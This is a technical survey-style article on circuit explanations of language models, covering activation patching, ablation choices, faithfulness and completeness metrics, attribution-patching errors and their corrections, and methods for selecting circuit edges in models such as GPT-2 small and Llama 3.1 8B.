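# Truncated circuit explanations of language models and whether they stay faithful

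## What a circuit explanation is and what it costs to compute

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. It identifies the parts of the network involved and the connections that carry results between them. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of turning them into algorithms that people can follow. The field began with image-recognition networks and has largely moved on to language models. Part of the field's appeal is its potential use in oversight. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good circuit might expose reasoning steps that a model never puts into words.

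Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections between its main components, and a mid-sized one has millions. Testing each connection exactly is slow at best, and no one could read the full result. Researchers therefore estimate which connections matter and keep only a limited number. Truncation means leaving out parts of an explanation to fit a limit on computation, memory or reading time, and that limit is called the budget. It is hard to know whether the truncated explanation still describes the model.

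### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text, and a stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position and uses these weights to combine transformed versions of the vectors there. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, using thousands of neurons that each produce a single number.

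Every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later components take as their input (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The input to a head in the tenth layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP layer below it. Each of these terms can count as a separate connection, even between components many layers apart.

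The result is the computation graph, in which the nodes are the model's components and each edge carries one node's output to another node's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, offered as the explanation of a behaviour. Researchers have most often drawn this graph for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 117 million parameters (the numbers set during training) and twelve layers of twelve attention heads. In *MechRL* (2026), its graph has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the number of edges at 32,491.

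We can reproduce that figure by counting the inputs to each component. A head has three inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each can receive information from the token's starting vector and from every component in the layers below. A head in the last layer has 144 possible sources for each input, or 432 incoming edges. Across all layers, the heads account for 31,320 edges, the MLP layers for 1,014 and the final output for 157. The count grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so it becomes a problem in larger models.

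Testing only nodes would take less work, but a node test shows that a head matters without showing which later components depend on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) works on edges for this reason, arguing that much of what a transformer does consists of later heads building on the output of earlier ones, and that only edges represent these dependencies.

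Nodes can also be smaller than heads and MLP layers. Each neuron can be a node, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers have preferred features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained dictionary picks out. A feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that a person can name. Researchers disagree about whether features are worth the extra work. Arora and colleagues built circuits from raw neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found them about as small and as accurate as circuits built from features. Using either neurons or features makes the graph much larger. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so it would have more than 600 million neuron-to-neuron edges between layers.

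### Patching and ablation

To find out which edges matter, researchers need a behaviour they can score. They usually use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to" and must predict the next word. The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to giving the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The task remains a standard test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

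Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to such a score. Researchers first run the model on a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the original with the decisive fact changed. In the example, "Sally" might replace the second "John", so that Mary and John become about equally good answers. They store every activation (the numbers each component produces) from that run. Then they run the model on the original prompt, replace one component's activation with the stored value, let the later layers recompute, and measure the new logit difference. A large drop means the component carried information that the answer depends on. Testing each component takes a separate run of the model.

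Patching an edge is more delicate, because only one receiver should get the altered value. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v as a sum over its incoming edges:

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

Here z is the sender's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The formula gives the ordinary model on the original prompt when every i is 1, and on the corrupted prompt when every i is 0. A circuit has some edges at each value, usually with i = 0 for the great majority.

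Switching a component off in this way is called ablation, and researchers must choose what value replaces its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, and later components may rely on a steady average output from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to preserve the grammar while removing information about which name was repeated. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another single input, exactly as in activation patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*,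 arguing that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real input would produce. Hanna and colleagues think the mean is a reasonable substitute in practice.

The choice can decide whether a search succeeds. Conmy and colleagues ran their search on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The search did poorly on both with corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters because it partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that if the corrupted sentence differs only by a random name, the circuit is one for preferring the right name to a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the right name.

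### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads whose patching changed the logit difference most directly, then for the heads that fed those, and so on. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out a procedure a person could follow. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to turn attention away from John. Name mover heads, near the output, then attend to the remaining name and copy it. When Wang and colleagues simulated these heads attending fully to one name, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

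Of the other four classes, previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. Backup name mover heads do little of the copying until someone ablates the regular name mover heads, and then do enough of it that the logit difference falls by only 5%.

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, this was the largest end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time. It was truncated from the start, because it explained only attention and left all the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour, so these later layers contribute something that the explanation omits.

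### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues regard it as what justifies studying a circuit at all: if the simplified model behaves differently from the real one, conclusions about it may not carry over. The common formula is

faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

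where L is the average score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model's score.

On the IOI task, the full model scores 3.56 and the 26-head circuit scores 3.10, a shortfall of 0.46. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, L(∅) is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. If the ablated model slightly prefers the right name, with L(∅) = 0.5, the same circuit's faithfulness is 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85. The ratio can also exceed 1. With a baseline of 0, a circuit that left out the negative name movers and scored 4.20 would have a faithfulness of 1.18, even though the omission would make it a worse description of the model. Ratios above 1 are not rare.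 When Mueller and colleagues selected edges in Google's Gemma-2 2B for their positive effect on the IOI task, the best method's faithfulness averaged 3.20 over circuits of different sizes.

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Researchers disagree about how far to trust any of these measures, as the title of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) indicates.

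A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give a toy case: a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and the answer comes out right if either of them works. One sub-circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. Completeness is the requirement that a circuit contain every component that contributes. To test it, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model and compare what is left. The gap

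| L(C without K) − L(M without K) |

should be small for every K inside the circuit. In the toy case, let K be the whole first sub-circuit. The explanation is then empty and scores nothing, while the model carries on with the second.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gap between circuit and model was small when they removed random sets or one class of heads at a time. But a greedy search, which added nodes to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest of these tests, and the easier ones did not reveal the failure.

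A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the heads in the standard explanation was more faithful than the fuller circuit. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. But removing components at random was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

Later work often uses "completeness" for a different test that takes less compute. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit and compute the faithfulness of the rest of the model. A perfect circuit then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, since nothing outside it can do the task. They reached near-perfect values on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this test shows much. Damaging part of a mechanism is often enough to ruin the output, so a ruined output is weak evidence that the circuit contained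 the whole mechanism. They report no completeness figure for ordinary language models, and they trained a small model with a known circuit to have one case where the true answer was available.

Minimality, the opposite requirement, is that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each node, there must be some set K of other nodes such that, once K is removed, removing the node as well noticeably changes the score. K is removed first because removing a redundant node makes no difference while its duplicates remain. Every head in the IOI circuit passed this test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

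*Circuit Tracing*, a March 2025 article from Anthropic, describes attribution graphs, which show the features active on a single prompt and how they affect one another. Each graph has a "completeness score", which is the share of its nodes' inputs, weighted by influence on the output, that comes from features or tokens in the graph rather than from error nodes. Error nodes represent activation that the dictionary failed to reproduce. The score's name can mislead, because computing it doesn't involve removing any part of the model, and a graph with a high score can still lack a backup mechanism that was idle on that prompt.

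### Where the budget goes

Model runs take the most computation. Exact patching of N components requires N separate interventions for each prompt (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026), so the number of runs grows in proportion to both the components and the prompts. Testing each edge of GPT-2 small once on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million prompt evaluations. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed a search of this kind, which tries removing one edge after another. On a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours. Attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, took 21 seconds.

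Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer. If the time per run grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the measured time extrapolates to larger models as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Edges | One test per edge, 200 prompts, one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 32,491 | 5.2 hours (measured) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 1.59 million | about 2 years (estimate) |
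| CodeLlama-13B | 13 billion | about 3.87 million | about 8 years (estimate) |

The edge count for Llama 3.1 8B applies the arithmetic used above for GPT-2 small to 32 layers of 32 heads. The count for CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta, comes from Bhaskar and colleagues. The time estimates are rough and probably too high, because a model as small as GPT-2 leaves much of an H100 idle. Even at a tenth of the estimate, Llama 3.1 8B would take ten weeks. Mueller and colleagues dropped any method that needed more than a week, so they have no exact edge scores for Gemma-2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), reports the same problem for the largest models.

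Single-edge patches do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and a company with a thousand H100s could finish the two-year job in less than a day. That would produce scores for only one behaviour on 200 prompts. The job would also test each edge only with all the others present, so the scores would be weak evidence of what happens when thousands of edges are patched at once. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and at the measured rate, testing every pair would take nearly ten years on one processor.

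Memory is a separate constraint. Some methods use gradient descent to learn a mask over all edges together, which requires the model to store the output of every earlier component separately, whereas an ordinary transformer stores only the running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100s to do this for CodeLlama-13B. Mueller and colleagues tried another mask-learning method and could not fit their larger models on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, even with one prompt at a time. Explanations built from features also require training the dictionary before any search begins.

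Using more prompts makes the search take longer. When Bhaskar and colleagues doubled the prompts from 200 to 400, the time for the edge-by-edge search somewhat more than doubled, to 40,759 seconds. Leaving out prompts to save time has consequences, because a circuit describes the model only on the kind of prompt used in the search. Wang and colleagues showed this on their own example by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again ("Mary had a good day") between the two clauses. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the added "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis does not cover.

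Finally, a circuit explanation requires human attention, and faster hardware does not reduce the amount needed. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, whose classes Wang and colleagues had worked out largely by hand. By coincidence, one of the two circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B also has 1,041 edges, which is 0.03% of the model's total. The circuit's accuracy on true-or-false logic puzzles was 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the CodeLlama circuits, formed a conjecture about it, and left the rest uninterpreted.

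### Where an explanation is cut

Each of these limits leads researchers to cut or approximate at a particular point. They choose a limited set of prompts, so they miss mechanisms that those prompts don't activate. If they work with features, they use a dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, which leaves some of the computation in the reconstruction error. They replace exact patching with approximate scores, which can rank an important edge near the bottom. They cap the number of edges, which can remove many contributions that look negligible individually but matter in combination. For attribution graphs, they also prune whatever falls below an influence threshold to make the graph small enough to read. A single explanation can involve all five steps, and researchers can't tell from a final faithfulness score which of them removed something important.

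## Attribution patching and the size of its errors

Exact patching is too slow for most work on larger models, so researchers usually begin with estimates and use them to choose what to keep in a circuit. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, gets these estimates from gradients and needs very little compute. Its errors range from about 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model, the kind of component and how researchers measure the error.

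### Estimating every effect at once

Take one component and treat the rest of the computation as fixed. Let a be its activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and let δ = a′ − a. Let s(a) be the model's score, such as the logit difference, as a function of that activation. Activation patching measures

true effect = s(a + δ) − s(a)

Close to a, a smooth curve stays near its tangent, so s(a + δ) is roughly s(a) + ∇s(a) · δ. Here ∇s(a) is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Subtracting s(a) leaves

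estimated effect = ∇s(a) · δ

If a component outputs two numbers, with gradient (0.5, −1) and δ = (2, 0.3), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.3, or 0.7.

Three passes through the model give every value in this formula. A forward pass on the original prompt gives a for every component, and a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every a′. A backward pass, which is also used to compute gradients during training, then applies the chain rule from the score back to the earliest layer, calculating the gradient at every component along the way. Each component then needs only one small multiplication. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them exactly would take 2.7 billion runs.

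Scoring edges takes hardly any more compute. All the edges into a component add to the same input, so they share one gradient. Multiplying that gradient by the change in one sender's output gives the estimate for that sender's edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used this method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), to score every edge in the graph and rank the edges by absolute value.

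### Why the slope can mislead

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a to a′. Suppose instead that the score is a sigmoid of the activation, s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If the patch moves a from −6 to 6, the slope at the start is about 0.0025, so the estimate is 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. The true change is 0.995, more than 30 times the estimate, so a component that controls almost the whole score would rank near the bottom. The estimate can also be too large. If the patch moves a from 0 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, three times the true change of 0.498.

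Attention weights behave like this. When only one key changes, a head's weight on that position is a sigmoid of the match between query and key. If the head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the curve is almost flat there, so the gradient gives a small estimate for the effect of changing the key, even if the change would move the head's attention elsewhere.

The estimate fails completely with some metrics. The KL divergence is at its minimum of 0 when nothing is patched, so every gradient at that point is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference.

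They also checked their estimates against exact patching, on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice the true size. Still, on two of three tasks EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues, which measures each effect exactly. This is possible because most edges have almost no effect, and a crude estimate can separate them from the few that matter. But agreement with a hand-found circuit is a weak test of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0.

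### Repairs to the gradient

AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) focuses on underestimates. It ranks components by attribution patching and then patches the highest-ranked ones exactly. Exact patching reveals any overestimates among them, but a component whose effect is underestimated may rank too low to be checked.

Their first fix addresses saturated attention. For each patched query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. The linear approximation then covers only the computation after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

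The second repair, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, deals with cancellation. A component can push the score up directly and push it down through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 20% gives −0.96, which shrinks the estimated total to 0.04. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer and recomputes all the estimates, repeats this for each layer, then averages the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer. On attention components in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from computing the attention weights exactly rather than from GradDrop.

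Hanna and colleagues replaced the gradient at a single point with an average over several points, a technique from image recognition called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG (2024), blends the token vectors of the corrupted and original prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Some point along this path usually has a useful slope even where the starting point has none, so the method also works with the KL divergence. With five points, it takes about five times as long as EAP. On the sigmoid above, averaging five gradients gives 0.984 instead of 0.03. EAP-IG originally took each gradient at the end of its segment of the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes it in the middle, which reduces the numerical error from order 1/T to order 1/T² for T points without extra computation.

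On real models the gain in accuracy is much smaller than on the sigmoid. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the difference in total error between EAP-IG and EAP was small relative to the errors themselves. EAP-IG's ranking of all edges matched the exact ranking less closely than EAP's did. But EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and often much more so, apparently because EAP-IG did better on the top 50 or so edges. For subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. Averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

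The gain in accuracy may be small because a blended prompt changes every component at once, whereas exact patching changes only one. Using more points therefore brings EAP-IG closer to a slightly different quantity than the one exact patching measures. Its scores can also shift with the choice of prompts.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the single backward pass but replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Its rules treat two things as constants: the attention weights in an attention head and the scaling factor in a normalisation layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size. For a neuron with the common GELU activation function, they replace the slope of the curve with the ratio of output to input. These rules remove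 many of the local slopes that make gradients erratic, and RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, up to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B. In the most favourable case, the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so estimates that were all exactly double the true effects would score a perfect 1. The attention rule holds attention weights constant, so no credit passes back through queries and keys. A head that matters only because it redirects a later head's attention, as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do, therefore gets no credit by that route.

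### The second-order term

None of these repairs tells a researcher how wrong a given estimate is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term of the Taylor expansion:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes between the original and patched activations, so the first term makes up most of the error for small patches.

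The full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with δ. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient g. A second backward pass, through the calculation of g · δ, gives Hδ. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate is the Hessian-vector correction. Comparing the two numbers gives the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

Curvature would change the estimate by about a tenth if R is 0.1, and could double or cancel it if R is 1.

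When the sigmoid's input moves from −6 to 6, the second-order term is 0.177 and R is about 6, a clear sign that the first-order estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term only raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21, because the curve bends far more in the middle than at the start. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. The bound on the remainder then falls in proportion to 1/K². Five steps on the sigmoid give 0.991, within half a percent of the true change.

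A correction that needs less compute uses only the curvature of the patched component. For an MLP neuron, this is the second derivative of its activation function, which requires no extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature is almost unrelated to the real error. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Corrections based on the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The neuron's output still passes through the rest of the model, and the curvature that matters may be many layers away. For example, a neuron's activation function can be nearly linear at its current input while its output feeds an attention head that is about to switch from one token to another.

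Zhang and Wang say this explains why earlier fixes fall short. They compared the methods directly on Pythia-410M, using neurons measured before their activation function. Plain attribution patching had an error of 35.2%, AtP* 33.8% and the Hessian correction 11.7%, though the AtP* figure deserves little weight.

Zhang and Wang had no official code for AtP*, so they rebuilt it from the description. Their account of GradDrop differs from the original, and they say it needs a single backward pass, whereas the original needs one per layer. The comparison may not test the method Kramár and colleagues proposed.

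### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the top-5 error. They take the five attention heads with the largest true effects, average the absolute errors in the estimated effects, and divide by the range of true effects. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, eight of which are in the table. The tasks include IOI, factual completion ("The Eiffel Tower is located in") and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year.

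| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
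| Gemma-2 9B | Factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The lowest error is the least reliable because Gemma splits a two-digit year into separate tokens, which the task isn't designed for. Zhang and Wang left out the other corrections for that reason. The next lowest error is 14.8%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on IOI.

On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, five correction steps remove 82% of the error. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, five steps remove only 6% to 23% of the error, depending on the model. Averaging the gradient over more points along one head's own path should bring the estimate closer to the true effect, but on IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that part of the measured error comes from something other than curvature.

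Errors also depend on the kind of component. The typical attention head has a median error of 4% to 7%, so the top-5 figures describe the heads that matter most and whose effects attribution patching estimates least accurately. Median errors are 33% to 35% for neurons measured before their activation function and 4% to 6% for neurons measured after it, because the patch then doesn't pass through that nonlinear function. Estimates for features are even more accurate. On two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects.

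Errors in attribution patching can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) helps detect that a name has appeared twice. Its true effect on IOI is 0.765, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The head would just miss a circuit limited to 26 heads, the size of the one Wang and colleagues found. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a clear warning that the estimate may be wrong. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th, which is high enough to include the head in the circuit.

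Better scores usually produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang built circuits for six combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark. In five of the six, five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2 2B, where circuits from plain EAP scores stayed closer to the full model's behaviour.

### What correction costs

Correcting every component may be unnecessary if the reliability score can identify the bad estimates. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang corrected only the heads with a score of at least 0.1 and obtained 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a stricter threshold of 0.3 selected 7% to 19% of components and reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

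The score produces many false alarms when used to detect large errors. In one test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 selected 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but almost two thirds of the selected components had smaller errors. The score did much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest patches.

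The claimed saving from selection is also uncertain. The reliability score is the size of the one-step correction divided by the estimate, so computing a component's score also produces its correction. Selection saves work only if the scores take less computation than the corrections, or if the corrections use several steps.

The correction as a whole has a similar difficulty. An exact patch takes one forward pass, so a correction that takes two backward passes for each component would be slower than the measurement it replaces. Zhang and Wang instead run one joint calculation for all components and read off each one's share, but this mixes a component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng, October 2026) measured those interactions. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, with all 1,152 heads included,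 they were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature.

At least for neurons, second-order analysis is more useful for explaining the errors than for correcting them, because exact patching was faster in these tests. One Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. On Gemma-2 9B, a four-step correction of 256 neurons in a layer took about 132 seconds, while measuring all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

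Their new method, GUIDED-AP, uses the time for exact measurements instead. It relies on many neurons' errors having the same sign on a given prompt. When allowed 256 measurements per layer, GUIDED-AP uses 64 on a sample spread evenly from the lowest-ranked neurons to the highest. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate it doesn't check. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

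This reduced the average error by 11% to 26% across three models and three tasks, compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. The sample has to be even, because the average error rose in eight of nine cases when the median error came from the largest estimates instead. The correction probably helps little with circuits, because adding the same number to every unchecked estimate doesn't change their order. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

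GUIDED-AP can also learn each component's usual error from earlier prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%, probably because the heads had been measured mostly on prompts where their estimates were large. Where the method helps, it must be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the learning required. For a circuit search on 200 prompts, it would be better to check the largest estimates exactly.

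The largest model in any of these comparisons is Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer. The October 2026 tests covered three of its layers, with 10 to 40 prompts per task. Plain attribution patching had an average error below 2% on two of the three tasks. This figure is the sum of the neuron errors over a whole layer divided by the sum of the effects, and it is a poor guide to the error for the most important heads. On factual prompts in Gemma-2 9B, the neuron error measured this way is 1.8%, while the top-5 error for heads is 61%.

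The largest model with exact comparisons for attention components is Pythia-12B, used by Kramár and colleagues. The evidence for edges comes from much smaller models. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact edge scores in GPT-2 small, but the exact scores required too much compute for models of 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

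## Keeping only the highest-scoring edges

After scoring every edge, researchers have to decide which ones to keep. The quickest method is to keep a chosen number of the highest-scoring edges. Slower methods test or train the edges together, so whether an edge stays depends on what else is in the circuit. These methods often find smaller or more faithful circuits, though not on every task.

### Four ways to choose the edges

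Top-k selection keeps the k edges with the highest scores. Mueller and colleagues point out that the resulting circuit often has no unbroken path from input to output. Suppose the edge from head A to head B scores 0.9, the edge from B to the output scores 0.1, and the edge from head C to the output scores 0.3. With k = 2, top-k selection keeps A→B and C→output. A→B then has no effect, because the edge from B to the output still carries B's activation from the corrupted prompt.

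Greedy growth avoids such dead ends by starting from the output. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. If no other edge in the example scores above 0.1, it adds C→output, then B→output, and can add A→B only after that. Every edge it keeps can affect the output, but it may have to add a low-scoring edge before it can reach a high-scoring one.

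With both rules, researchers must decide how to treat edges with negative scores, which make the right answer less likely. Ranking by signed score leaves these edges out and produces circuits that do the task well, while circuits ranked by absolute value keep them and match the model more closely, including its mistakes.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the edge-by-edge search by Conmy and colleagues, needs no scores in advance. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it takes one incoming edge e, replaces what the edge carries with the corrupted value, and runs the model. It removes the edge for good if

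KL(M, C without e) − KL(M, C) < τ

where M is the full model, C is the circuit as it stands, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise it restores the edge and moves on to the next. Each test depends on what the search has already removed, so the order of the tests can change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. If 32,000 removals each raised it by just under 0.001, the total would be nearly 32. By comparison, a circuit that picked between the two names at random would have a divergence of only about 0.69 from a model that was certain of the answer. Most removals change almost nothing, so the real total is far lower, but finding it requires running the search and measuring the circuit.

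On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the IOI task, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads when the score was the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. When the score was the KL divergence, ACDC kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep. It lets the i in the earlier patching formula take any value between 0 and 1, so an edge with i = 0.7 carries 70% of its current activation and 30% of the corrupted one. The output then changes smoothly with every i, so gradient descent can adjust all of them at once while the model's weights stay fixed. The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for missing a target number of edges, and the target shrinks during training. At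 the end, edges with i above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching small circuits until they added a second mask for each node, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges together.

They compared three methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using 200 prompts to search for circuits and 36,084 others to test them. Each circuit kept roughly 1,100 of the edges in GPT-2 small, or about 3.4%.

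| Method | Search time on one H100 | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, top-k | 21 seconds | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 |
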